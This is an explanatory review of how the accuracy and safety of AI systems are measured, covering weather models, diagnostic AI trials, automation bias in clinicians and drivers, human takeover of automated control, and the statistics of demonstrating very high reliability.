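Nobody measures the temperature in every grid cell, so researchers score forecasts against an analysis, an estimate of the weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Two such estimates are ERA5 and the operational analysis that ECMWF uses to start its daily forecasts. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 record-heat cases in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both.

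AI weather models learn the peculiarities of their training data, such as how it represents temperatures in mountains, and do best when they are scored against the same data. WeatherNext 2 and GenCast beat the physics-based ensemble at every lead time when scored against the operational analysis. When they were scored against ERA5 instead, the ensemble beat them on the Brier score for records at 72 hours, though they won at 84. In a test on 2020, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat the ensemble when scored against ERA5 but came last when scored against the operational analysis.

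Van Velthoven and colleagues found a similar reversal when they reran the comparison of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES for 2020. In two-day forecasts of the same heat and cold records, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when all forecasts were scored against ERA5, but larger errors when all were scored against the operational analysis. Zhang and colleagues had followed the usual practice of scoring AI models against ERA5 and HRES against its own analysis. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference.

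Thermometer readings are a more independent check, although both analyses use them. Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts with readings from 5,778 weather stations and found that WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for record heat by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. GenCast improved it by 7% and 16%. Yet about half of the record temperatures at the stations were hotter than every forecast in either AI ensemble, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble.

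The October studies make it hard to maintain that AI generally fails on record heat. But a forecaster who reads a single-value model's output as the likely peak will still underestimate extremes, because that output is near the middle of the possible outcomes. The case for caution is also stronger for wind than for heat. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) warn in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems* that tests so far cover a few years at most, which is short for atmospheric processes, and both October studies tested AI ensembles on a single year. A local record also need not be new to a model trained on the whole globe, since a temperature never recorded in London may be ordinary in Madrid.

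### Sensitivity, specificity and the reference standard

Researchers can check a weather forecast by waiting for the weather, but to test a diagnostic program they must separately establish who has the disease. The best available method for doing this is called the reference standard. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the program flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the program does not flag.

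The trial behind IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised, shows how the measures work. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Ordinary clinic staff took the photographs for the program after four hours of training. For the reference standard, expert photographers took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the retina, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded them. The results for the 819 people with complete data were:

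| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Program says refer | 173 | 65 |
| Program says screen again in 12 months | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

Sensitivity was 87.4% (173 of 198) and specificity was 89.5% (556 of 621). Statistical adjustment, made partly because the trial had deliberately recruited extra patients at higher risk, changed these figures to 87.2% and 90.7%. Both exceeded the goals agreed in advance, which were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. However, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the goal. The program flagged all 16 patients with the most advanced form of the disease.

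An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. In that test, the experts who set the reference standard had looked at the same images as the program, so both would miss anything those images didn't show. The Wisconsin graders, by contrast, saw more than twice as much of the retina. A high score against a weak reference standard may therefore show only that the program and the experts missed the same things.

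Doctors and patients usually want to know how likely a flagged patient is to be ill. In the trial, 173 of the 238 people the program flagged (73%) had the disease. That share depends on how common the disease is. In a clinic where 5% of patients have it, the adjusted figures imply that the same program would flag about 44 of the 50 sick people in every 1,000, along with 88 healthy ones, so only one referral in three would be correct.

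Developers can also trade sensitivity against specificity by moving the threshold at which a program flags a case. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes PROVE-AI, a prospective study in which researchers set a melanoma program's threshold to catch 95% of melanomas. The program caught 96.8% but also flagged about six in ten of the lesions that were not melanoma.

### Recent studies of autonomous diagnosis

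A prospective study recruits patients first and collects their results afterwards, so researchers can't choose convenient cases from an archive. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three such studies of AEYE-DS, a later rival to IDx-DR that needs only one photograph per eye. The studies enrolled patients between 2020 and 2023. Sensitivity was 92% to 93% and specificity 89% to 94%, against a reference standard much like the one in the 2018 trial. In the first study, 12.3% of all patients had the disease, as did 60% of those the system flagged.

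Those results look better than IDx-DR's, but the two programs examined different patients, and the confidence interval for sensitivity in the first AEYE-DS study ran from 83% to 97%. One of the three studies drew its 317 people from another, so the total of more than 1,200 patients counts them twice. Several of the researchers work for the manufacturer.

Skin cancer diagnoses are harder to test because not everyone gets a biopsy, the reference standard. Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, followed the first 1,230 lesions that the program DERM assessed at an English hospital. Among the 353 lesions with a biopsy result, DERM's sensitivity was 95.3% and its specificity only 21%. But dermatologists biopsy lesions that worry them, so these figures leave out most of the harmless lesions that DERM correctly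 cleared. They also leave out any cancers among patients whom the hospital sent home without a biopsy. Earnshaw and colleagues acknowledge that their figures don't give DERM's full accuracy when it acts alone.

A smaller result from the same hospital is easier to interpret. National policy allows such programs to discharge patients without a human check, but this hospital had a dermatologist review every discharge that DERM proposed. The reviewers sent some patients to the clinic instead, and four of those patients had cancers that DERM had classified as benign.

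A Spanish breast-screening trial mostly avoided the missing-biopsy problem. According to the abstract on cancer.fr, 31,301 women had mammograms between March 2022 and January 2024, and the researchers applied two strategies to them in parallel. In one, two radiologists read every mammogram, while in the other, mammograms that the AI rated low-risk counted as normal without a human reading. Because radiologists also read the mammograms that the AI had cleared, they could find cancers it had missed. A cancer that everyone missed would stay hidden until it caused symptoms or showed up at a later screening.

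AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a strategy in which AI cleared some mammograms alone and supported radiologists in reading the rest. The strategy found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3 and cut the reading workload by 63.6%, while the share of women called back rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. The extra cancers are not evidence that the AI works well alone, because radiologists found them with AI support and a case that the AI cleared alone could not add to the count.

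Results also vary between settings. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of programs that clear or sort chest X-rays without a radiologist, found a median sensitivity of 97.8% and a median specificity of 94.8%. The confidence interval for specificity ran from 53.0% to 99.7%, so a hospital can't assume that its own results will match the median.

Prospective studies can also expose failures outside the AI model. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a Scottish study, reports that an old coding error made the mammography machines time out after 30 minutes of inactivity. As a result, 29.1% of the women's images never reached the AI. A test on archived images would have missed the fault because it would have started after the transfer step.

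### Where the person's response matters

Accuracy figures don't measure how people use a program's output, which affects the patient's outcome. DERM gave the correct exact diagnosis in 28.6% of the biopsied cases that no dermatologist had reviewed beforehand, compared with 61.6% for dermatologists. Earnshaw and colleagues worry that its wrong labels could sway the doctor who sees them. Testing this requires experiments with doctors, because comparing the labels with biopsies doesn't show how they affect doctors' decisions.

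People's responses to a forecast can change the outcome used to score it. If doctors treat a patient because of a sepsis warning and the patient stays well, the hospital's records show a warning followed by no sepsis, and a scorer would count a useful warning as a false alarm. Lerch and colleagues note that marketing researchers described the same problem in 1995 with sales forecasts, which can influence what products a company develops or advertises.

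### Why a good score on recorded driving can mislead

In a closed loop, the system under test changes its own later inputs. Consider two imaginary steering models and a recording of a careful driver. The driver stays about 3 centimetres from the middle of the lane, sometimes left and sometimes right, and removes a tenth of that offset, or 0.3 centimetres, each second. Model A pushes the car 1.5 centimetres to the right every second and never corrects the offset. Model B pushes it 2 centimetres to the right every second but also removes a tenth of the offset, as the driver does.

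The test compares each model's sideways movement with the driver's, second by second. Model A's typical error is about 1.5 centimetres and Model B's is 2.0, so Model A scores better. Model A's failure to correct hardly affects its score, because the driver almost never needed a correction larger than a few millimetres.

On the road, Model A's errors add up. With 85 centimetres to spare on each side, the car crosses the line after 57 seconds. Model B also drifts at first, but its corrections grow with the offset until they cancel the push, and the car settles 20 centimetres from the middle. Model A, the unsafe model, ranked first in the recorded test because the human driver had, in effect, put the car back near the middle before every prediction. The calculation also assumes that Model A's error doesn't grow as the car nears the edge of the lane. If it does grow, the car will cross the line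 sooner.

More recordings of careful driving would give the same ranking, but recordings that start well off-centre would help. If the car started 50 centimetres right of centre, the driver would steer back by 5 centimetres in the next second, while Model A would move another 1.5 centimetres further right, an error of 6.5 centimetres. But the developer would have to guess which unusual positions the model will get into. A simulator or a test track removes the guesswork, because the model's own steering determines its next input.

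Most AI weather models predict a few hours ahead and use the result as the starting point for the next step, so errors can build up over a ten-day forecast. A meteorologist can still score the tenth day against the weather that occurred. A patient's recorded glucose readings can't be used to test a new insulin controller this way. Testers can use them to find the first dose the controller would have given, but every later reading reflects the doses the patient actually received.

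## Experiments on people who follow or supervise AI

To estimate *m*, the share of a system's errors that a person acts on, researchers give people a system whose output is sometimes wrong and count how many errors they catch. Often the researchers have planted the errors. Tests against known outcomes can't measure *m*, because they don't show how people respond to the system's output.

### Planted errors in medical images

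In the best-known medical experiment of this kind, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

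| Radiologists | Scans graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Scans graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, misread more than half of the scans that the AI had labelled wrongly, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*.

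These figures don't translate directly into a value for *m*. Radiologists misgraded about a fifth of the scans even when the suggestion was correct, so some of the mistakes would have happened anyway. The experiment also compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, not reading with AI against reading without it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI product was imaginary, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they think comes from a machine. The suggestions were wrong on 12 of 40 scans, and a real product with that error rate would not stay in use for long.

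*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* did test readers both with and without an AI's marks. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without the marks but only 23% with them. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the result is weak evidence that experts are immune. The task may also matter, because a reader can check a marked artery by looking closely, whereas a BI-RADS grade is an overall judgement with no single feature to check.

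### Doctors who consult language models

Current AI gives doctors whole diagnoses in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 doctors in the trial had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which they could ignore. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

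Doctors who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. About 70% of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The scores cover six cases, including three in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have reduced the loss without eliminating it.

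It also had no group working without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that includes this comparison. Correct advice greatly improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were unaided. Non-specialists and junior trainees agreed with wrong output more often, and people deferred more when the output was harder to verify.

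When a doctor and a program make the same mistake, the doctor may have followed the program, or the case may have misled each of them separately. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes an experiment that can separate these explanations. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions only in some, chosen at random. They could submit up to three diagnoses per patient, and these included the correct one in 62.3% of consultations when the suggestions were hidden and 74.6% when they were visible.

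When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% if not. On these figures, roughly two-thirds of the matching mistakes would have happened without the AI. The 17-point difference may be automation bias, but with so few doctors it could be due to chance. The researchers had also picked difficult cases and barred the doctors from using reference works, and the authors' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant. Even so, the matches with hidden suggestions suggest that a doctor who finds the same cases difficult as the program does is a poor check on it, however sceptical the doctor is.

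### A program that assigns the radiologists

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. In the MASAI trial, an AI system scored each scan for cancer risk from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10, about 7% of the total, went to two radiologists, and almost all the others went to one. The system falls between advice and control because it could remove the second human check without anyone approving the decision, but a radiologist still read every scan.

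*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. The same 16 radiologists read scans for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group they would read. In the AI group, they saw the risk score from the start but saw the software's marks on suspicious areas only at the end of their own reading. For scans in roughly the top 1% of risk, they had instructions to call the woman back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. When the software failed to analyse a scan, the woman received standard care.

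The last results in the table come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

| Result | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
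| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so AI-supported screening passed the test, but the trial doesn't show that this screening prevents interval cancers.

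This is far stronger evidence than a reading experiment can give, because the results reflect everything radiologists did with the program's output during ordinary work. They called patients back for only 38.9% of the scans that the program placed in the highest risk group, so they weren't simply obeying it.

The program was meant to sway them, however. Hernström and colleagues showed radiologists the score to create a "beneficial bias", so that they would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. The drawback is that when a scan with cancer gets a low score, only one radiologist reads it instead of two, and that radiologist expects to find nothing. If the program tends to score one type of cancer too low, the overall results might not reveal it. Screening detected 31 invasive lobular cancers in the AI group and 40 in the other group. Chance could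 easily explain the difference, but these cancers can look subtle on a mammogram, so their detection rate is worth monitoring.

The trial took place in one part of Sweden, with one AI product and one make of mammography machine. All but two of the radiologists had more than five years' experience of screening. A hospital with junior readers can't assume it would get the same results, because inexperienced readers did much worse with planted errors.

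### Whether people and AI do better together

MASAI had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it can't show whether the radiologists improved on the program. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, dated January 2020 to June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while combinations gained in tasks that involved creating content. According to MIT Sloan, where two of the researchers work, combinations also succeed when people alone outperform the AI.

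That is a demanding comparison. Suppose a program is right 90% of the time, a doctor 80%, and the two together 85%. Vaccaro and colleagues would count the combination as a loss because the program does better alone, though it would be a gain for a hospital whose only alternative is an unaided doctor.

In a 2024 trial, doctors got little benefit from access to GPT-4, even though the model did better on its own. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, some with access to the model and some with conventional resources only. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

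A developer therefore can't claim that a system with human review is at least as accurate as the system alone. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled also predate today's models. Their findings suggest that human review will lower average accuracy more often as AI comes to outperform people at more decisions. Average accuracy also doesn't measure how severe each mistake is.

### Loss of skill

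People can catch a system's errors only while they can still do the task themselves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025) studied doctors in Poland who had begun to use AI that points out growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the doctors had become used to it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, as HMP Global Learning Network reports. The confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 points.

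The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, such as the mix of patients or the workload. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that was designed to test the question directly. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

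| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their average was also higher later, but this gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. The three inexperienced doctors with the lowest rates at the start did 25 or fewer examinations each in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Experienced doctors showed no measurable change. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a separate study by Okumura and colleagues as similarly reassuring.

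The Norwegian trial is better designed but does not fully rule out harm. It measured polyps of a certain size instead of adenomas, and a study of 13 people could miss a small loss of skill. The fall in Poland gives hospitals a reason to keep measuring performance without AI, but it has not yet been shown to be an effect of AI.

### Supervising a system that acts

Doctors in these studies still do much of the work, whereas a person who supervises a control system may do nothing for hours and then have to act within seconds. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this goes badly. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest, often the hardest, to the operator. They also ask the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

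Bainbridge drew on earlier vigilance experiments, in which even motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happened. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Taking over control is also difficult, because manual skill fades without practice and an operator who hasn't been controlling the process has only a vague idea of its present state. The plant is probably behaving abnormally by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

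Her argument also applies to the few seconds in which control passes from the machine to a person. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) analyses what could go wrong during this handover in a nuclear plant. The machine may signal for help too late. The person may take control without understanding what the reactor is doing, or may start the handover and not finish it. At Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, an incomplete switch from automatic to manual rod control caused excessive reactor power within about 40 seconds.

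Most handover experiments involve drivers in simulators. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers to take back control when there was no emergency. The drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds. They took longer when they had been reading. A designer who allowed only for the average time would therefore give the slowest drivers far too little time.

Drivers who take back control quickly may also do it badly. Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those given five seconds reacted faster but braked more and checked the surrounding traffic less. The time until a driver touches the wheel is easy to measure, but it shows little about whether the driver has understood the traffic situation.

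The direction of a driver's gaze doesn't reliably show whether they will intervene. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a highly reliable self-steering car on a test track for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a large garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had been told explicitly about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. This is strong evidence against assuming that a driver who passes a camera check will intervene, though it comes from a track where nobody's life was at risk.

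### Showing confidence and reasons

After the mammogram experiment, Dratsch suggested showing users how confident the system is, teaching them how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Researchers have since tested versions of the first two ideas.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a green, amber or red light. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the planted errors lowered scores about as much as in the 2025 trial, the added information prevented roughly half of that loss.

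The rating was an average from three language models of different families, so it was more like a second opinion than one model's confidence in its own answer. A light based on one model's own confidence would not have turned red when that model was confidently wrong. But if all three models share a mistake, the light will be green and the doctor may be less careful than without it. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the light together, so nobody can tell which of them helped.

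The evidence for explanations is harder to interpret. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats.

| Format of the answer | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the group without AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
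|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the first choice | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The figures from Spitzer and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the model's errors. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often with the reasoning as with no explanation. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, so the radiologists who saw it had better advice to follow. On the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning made no significant difference, although a separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy still favoured it.

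In this experiment, the radiologists who saw a ranked list were the most likely to adopt GPT-4's first choice when it was wrong, even though the FDA had favoured lists over single answers in its 2022 guidance. The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-4's first choice was wrong in seven cases with the list and in only four or five with the other formats, and the additional cases may have been ones that also mislead radiologists. The result is still a reason to test a list on users before relying on it as a safeguard.

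### Asking first and escalating alerts

Another remedy is to make people commit to an opinion before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tried this and two similar methods on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. They worked best for people who enjoy effortful thinking, but participants liked them least.

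Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested the same idea on 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who first recorded their own findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. In the simple model, asking for people's findings first may lower *m* and raise *v*, the share of correct outputs that people spoil. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the system's accuracy. MASAI used a partial version, in which radiologists read each scan before turning on the marks but after seeing the risk score. This shows that the method is practical for tens of thousands of patients, but not that it caused the good results.

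In cars, the usual remedy is an alert that becomes more insistent until the driver responds. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, published a study of 14 people who each drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles with the system on and received 3,858 warnings about their attention. Drivers learned to respond before the alerts escalated, but some also learned how long they could look away, and gave the road short bursts of attention between other activities. The test-track crashes suggest that responding to alerts may not be enough when the car makes a mistake.

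### Months without an error

Experiments have to make errors far more common than they are in use, or participants would encounter few or none. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set (30%) were wrong, and in the trials with ChatGPT half of the recommendations were. Most of the MASAI radiologists read more than 5,000 screening scans a year. If a program were wrong on one scan in 1,000, a radiologist reading 5,000 a year would encounter about five errors a year and take more than two years to encounter 12, along with thousands of correct results. Bainbridge's argument implies that people would do worse under those conditions than in the laboratory.

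Drivers in simulators can also benefit from recent practice. In a review of 129 studies, Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) found that people took over from automated driving faster if they had already done so earlier in the same experiment. On the road, a driver may commute for a year before first having to take over.

Other differences work in the opposite direction. Doctors in a written exercise can't examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, any of which might expose a wrong suggestion. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which researchers could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's input from those of doctors who hadn't, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying the input wholesale. But nobody planted errors in the trial, so it isn't evidence that the doctors would have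 caught one.

Long use can also improve performance. In MASAI, the gain in cancer detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues think the radiologists may have learned to work with the program and come to trust it more. That trust helps when the program is right but could make the radiologists slower to reject a wrong score.

Hospitals could measure whether staff catch an AI's mistakes by slipping test cases with known answers into routine work. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags to check that screeners are paying attention. A hospital could reveal the test before it affected anyone's treatment. A carmaker can't do the same with drivers who supervise automated steering, because a planted steering error on a public road could kill someone.

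## Counting failures in tests and in service

Developers can count the failures that occur in tests and in service instead of planting errors. Counting doesn't require knowing how the software works, which makes it attractive for learned models. But the worst failures are rare, so a system can run for years without one and still be more dangerous than the people it replaces.

### How long a clean record must be

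Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below *p*, testers need a clean run so long that a system failing at rate *p* would have at most a 5% chance of producing it:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*). The logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is very nearly −*p*, so:

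*n* ≈ 3/*p*

Under the rule of three in statistics, showing that the Maeslant Barrier meets its limit of one wrong decision to stay open in 100,000 would take about 300,000 simulated storms without a mistake. If each storm ran in real time for two and a half days, the test would last about 2,000 years, which agrees with CGI's estimate.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. For a flight-control system that may fail at most once in a billion hours, the rule requires 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying continuously more than 300 years.

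These are minimum figures, because any failure during the test means more miles are needed. One death would raise the 275 million miles to about 435 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human rate. Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. The human rate is 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough.

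Test driving alone therefore can't prove before launch that a fleet kills fewer people than human drivers do. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) points out that cars deployed before such proof exists might improve faster and save more lives overall, although one bad crash could turn the public against the whole industry.

### Why software engineers found no way round the numbers

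In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA looked for a quicker way to show that a system had only a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight.

One possible shortcut is to track how software improves as developers fix it, then extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of running it.

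Testing faster than real time works better, provided the system makes few decisions. If a computer can test one decision in a tenth of a second, a program that decides once a day needs about 16 months of testing before its developers can expect to see a failure at the target rate. A flight controller that decides ten times a second needs more than a million years. Systems that decide infrequently, including most advisory ones, are therefore much easier to test to a given level of safety than systems that steer.

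Developers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two of the three will fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test inputs and found that versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this happens partly because some inputs are harder than others, so if one version gets an input wrong, another is more likely to get it wrong too.

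Testing can expose this dependence but can't rule it out at very low failure rates. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and developers who assumed independence would overstate the system's reliability about a thousandfold.

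Littlewood and Strigini argued that a reasonable observer who starts with no opinion and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. Giving even odds on a billion hours would require seeing a billion hours without failure. An observer who expects a million hours without failure after a test of only 1,000 must have expected that before the test began.

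### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers do have reasons for such beliefs, including a good development process or a successful earlier product. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much confidence a track record justifies. If a method has produced *n* sufficiently reliable systems in *n* attempts, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that the next system will also be reliable enough is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the eleventh system still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. Even this estimate depends on the new system resembling the old ones, and engineers have no agreed measure of similarity for software.

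A good process and a long clean test together justify modestly more confidence than either would alone. Updates also interrupt the record, because a fix for one fault can introduce a worse one. Engineers can't add a new version's miles to the old version's unless they have evidence that the update did no harm. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a December 2025 message to a safety engineers' mailing list in which Strigini defended the RAND calculation and noted that it assumes the system and the way people use it stay the same. Driverless fleets rarely drive 275 million miles without a change in either.

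*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows that expert opinion also has a limit. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses. In the worst case, the system always fails if the expert is wrong, so a cautious assessor can claim only about one failure in 100 uses. For the assessor to claim one in 1,000, the expert would have to be 99.91% sure of the one-in-10,000 figure.

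Ashmore (2014) reaches a less pessimistic conclusion in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, showing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one useful case. He also warns that those who merely follow a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at integrity level 4, but also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

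Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, object to reading their earlier paper as setting a fixed numerical limit. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can afford. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant was supposed to fail at most once in 10 million demands, while a proposed newer design was supposed to fail at most once in a billion.

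### What simulation can add

A simulator can run a billion miles in the time a test fleet takes to drive a few thousand. Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long tests possible, but engineers now have to trust the simulated world and the program that classifies each simulated outcome as a failure or not.

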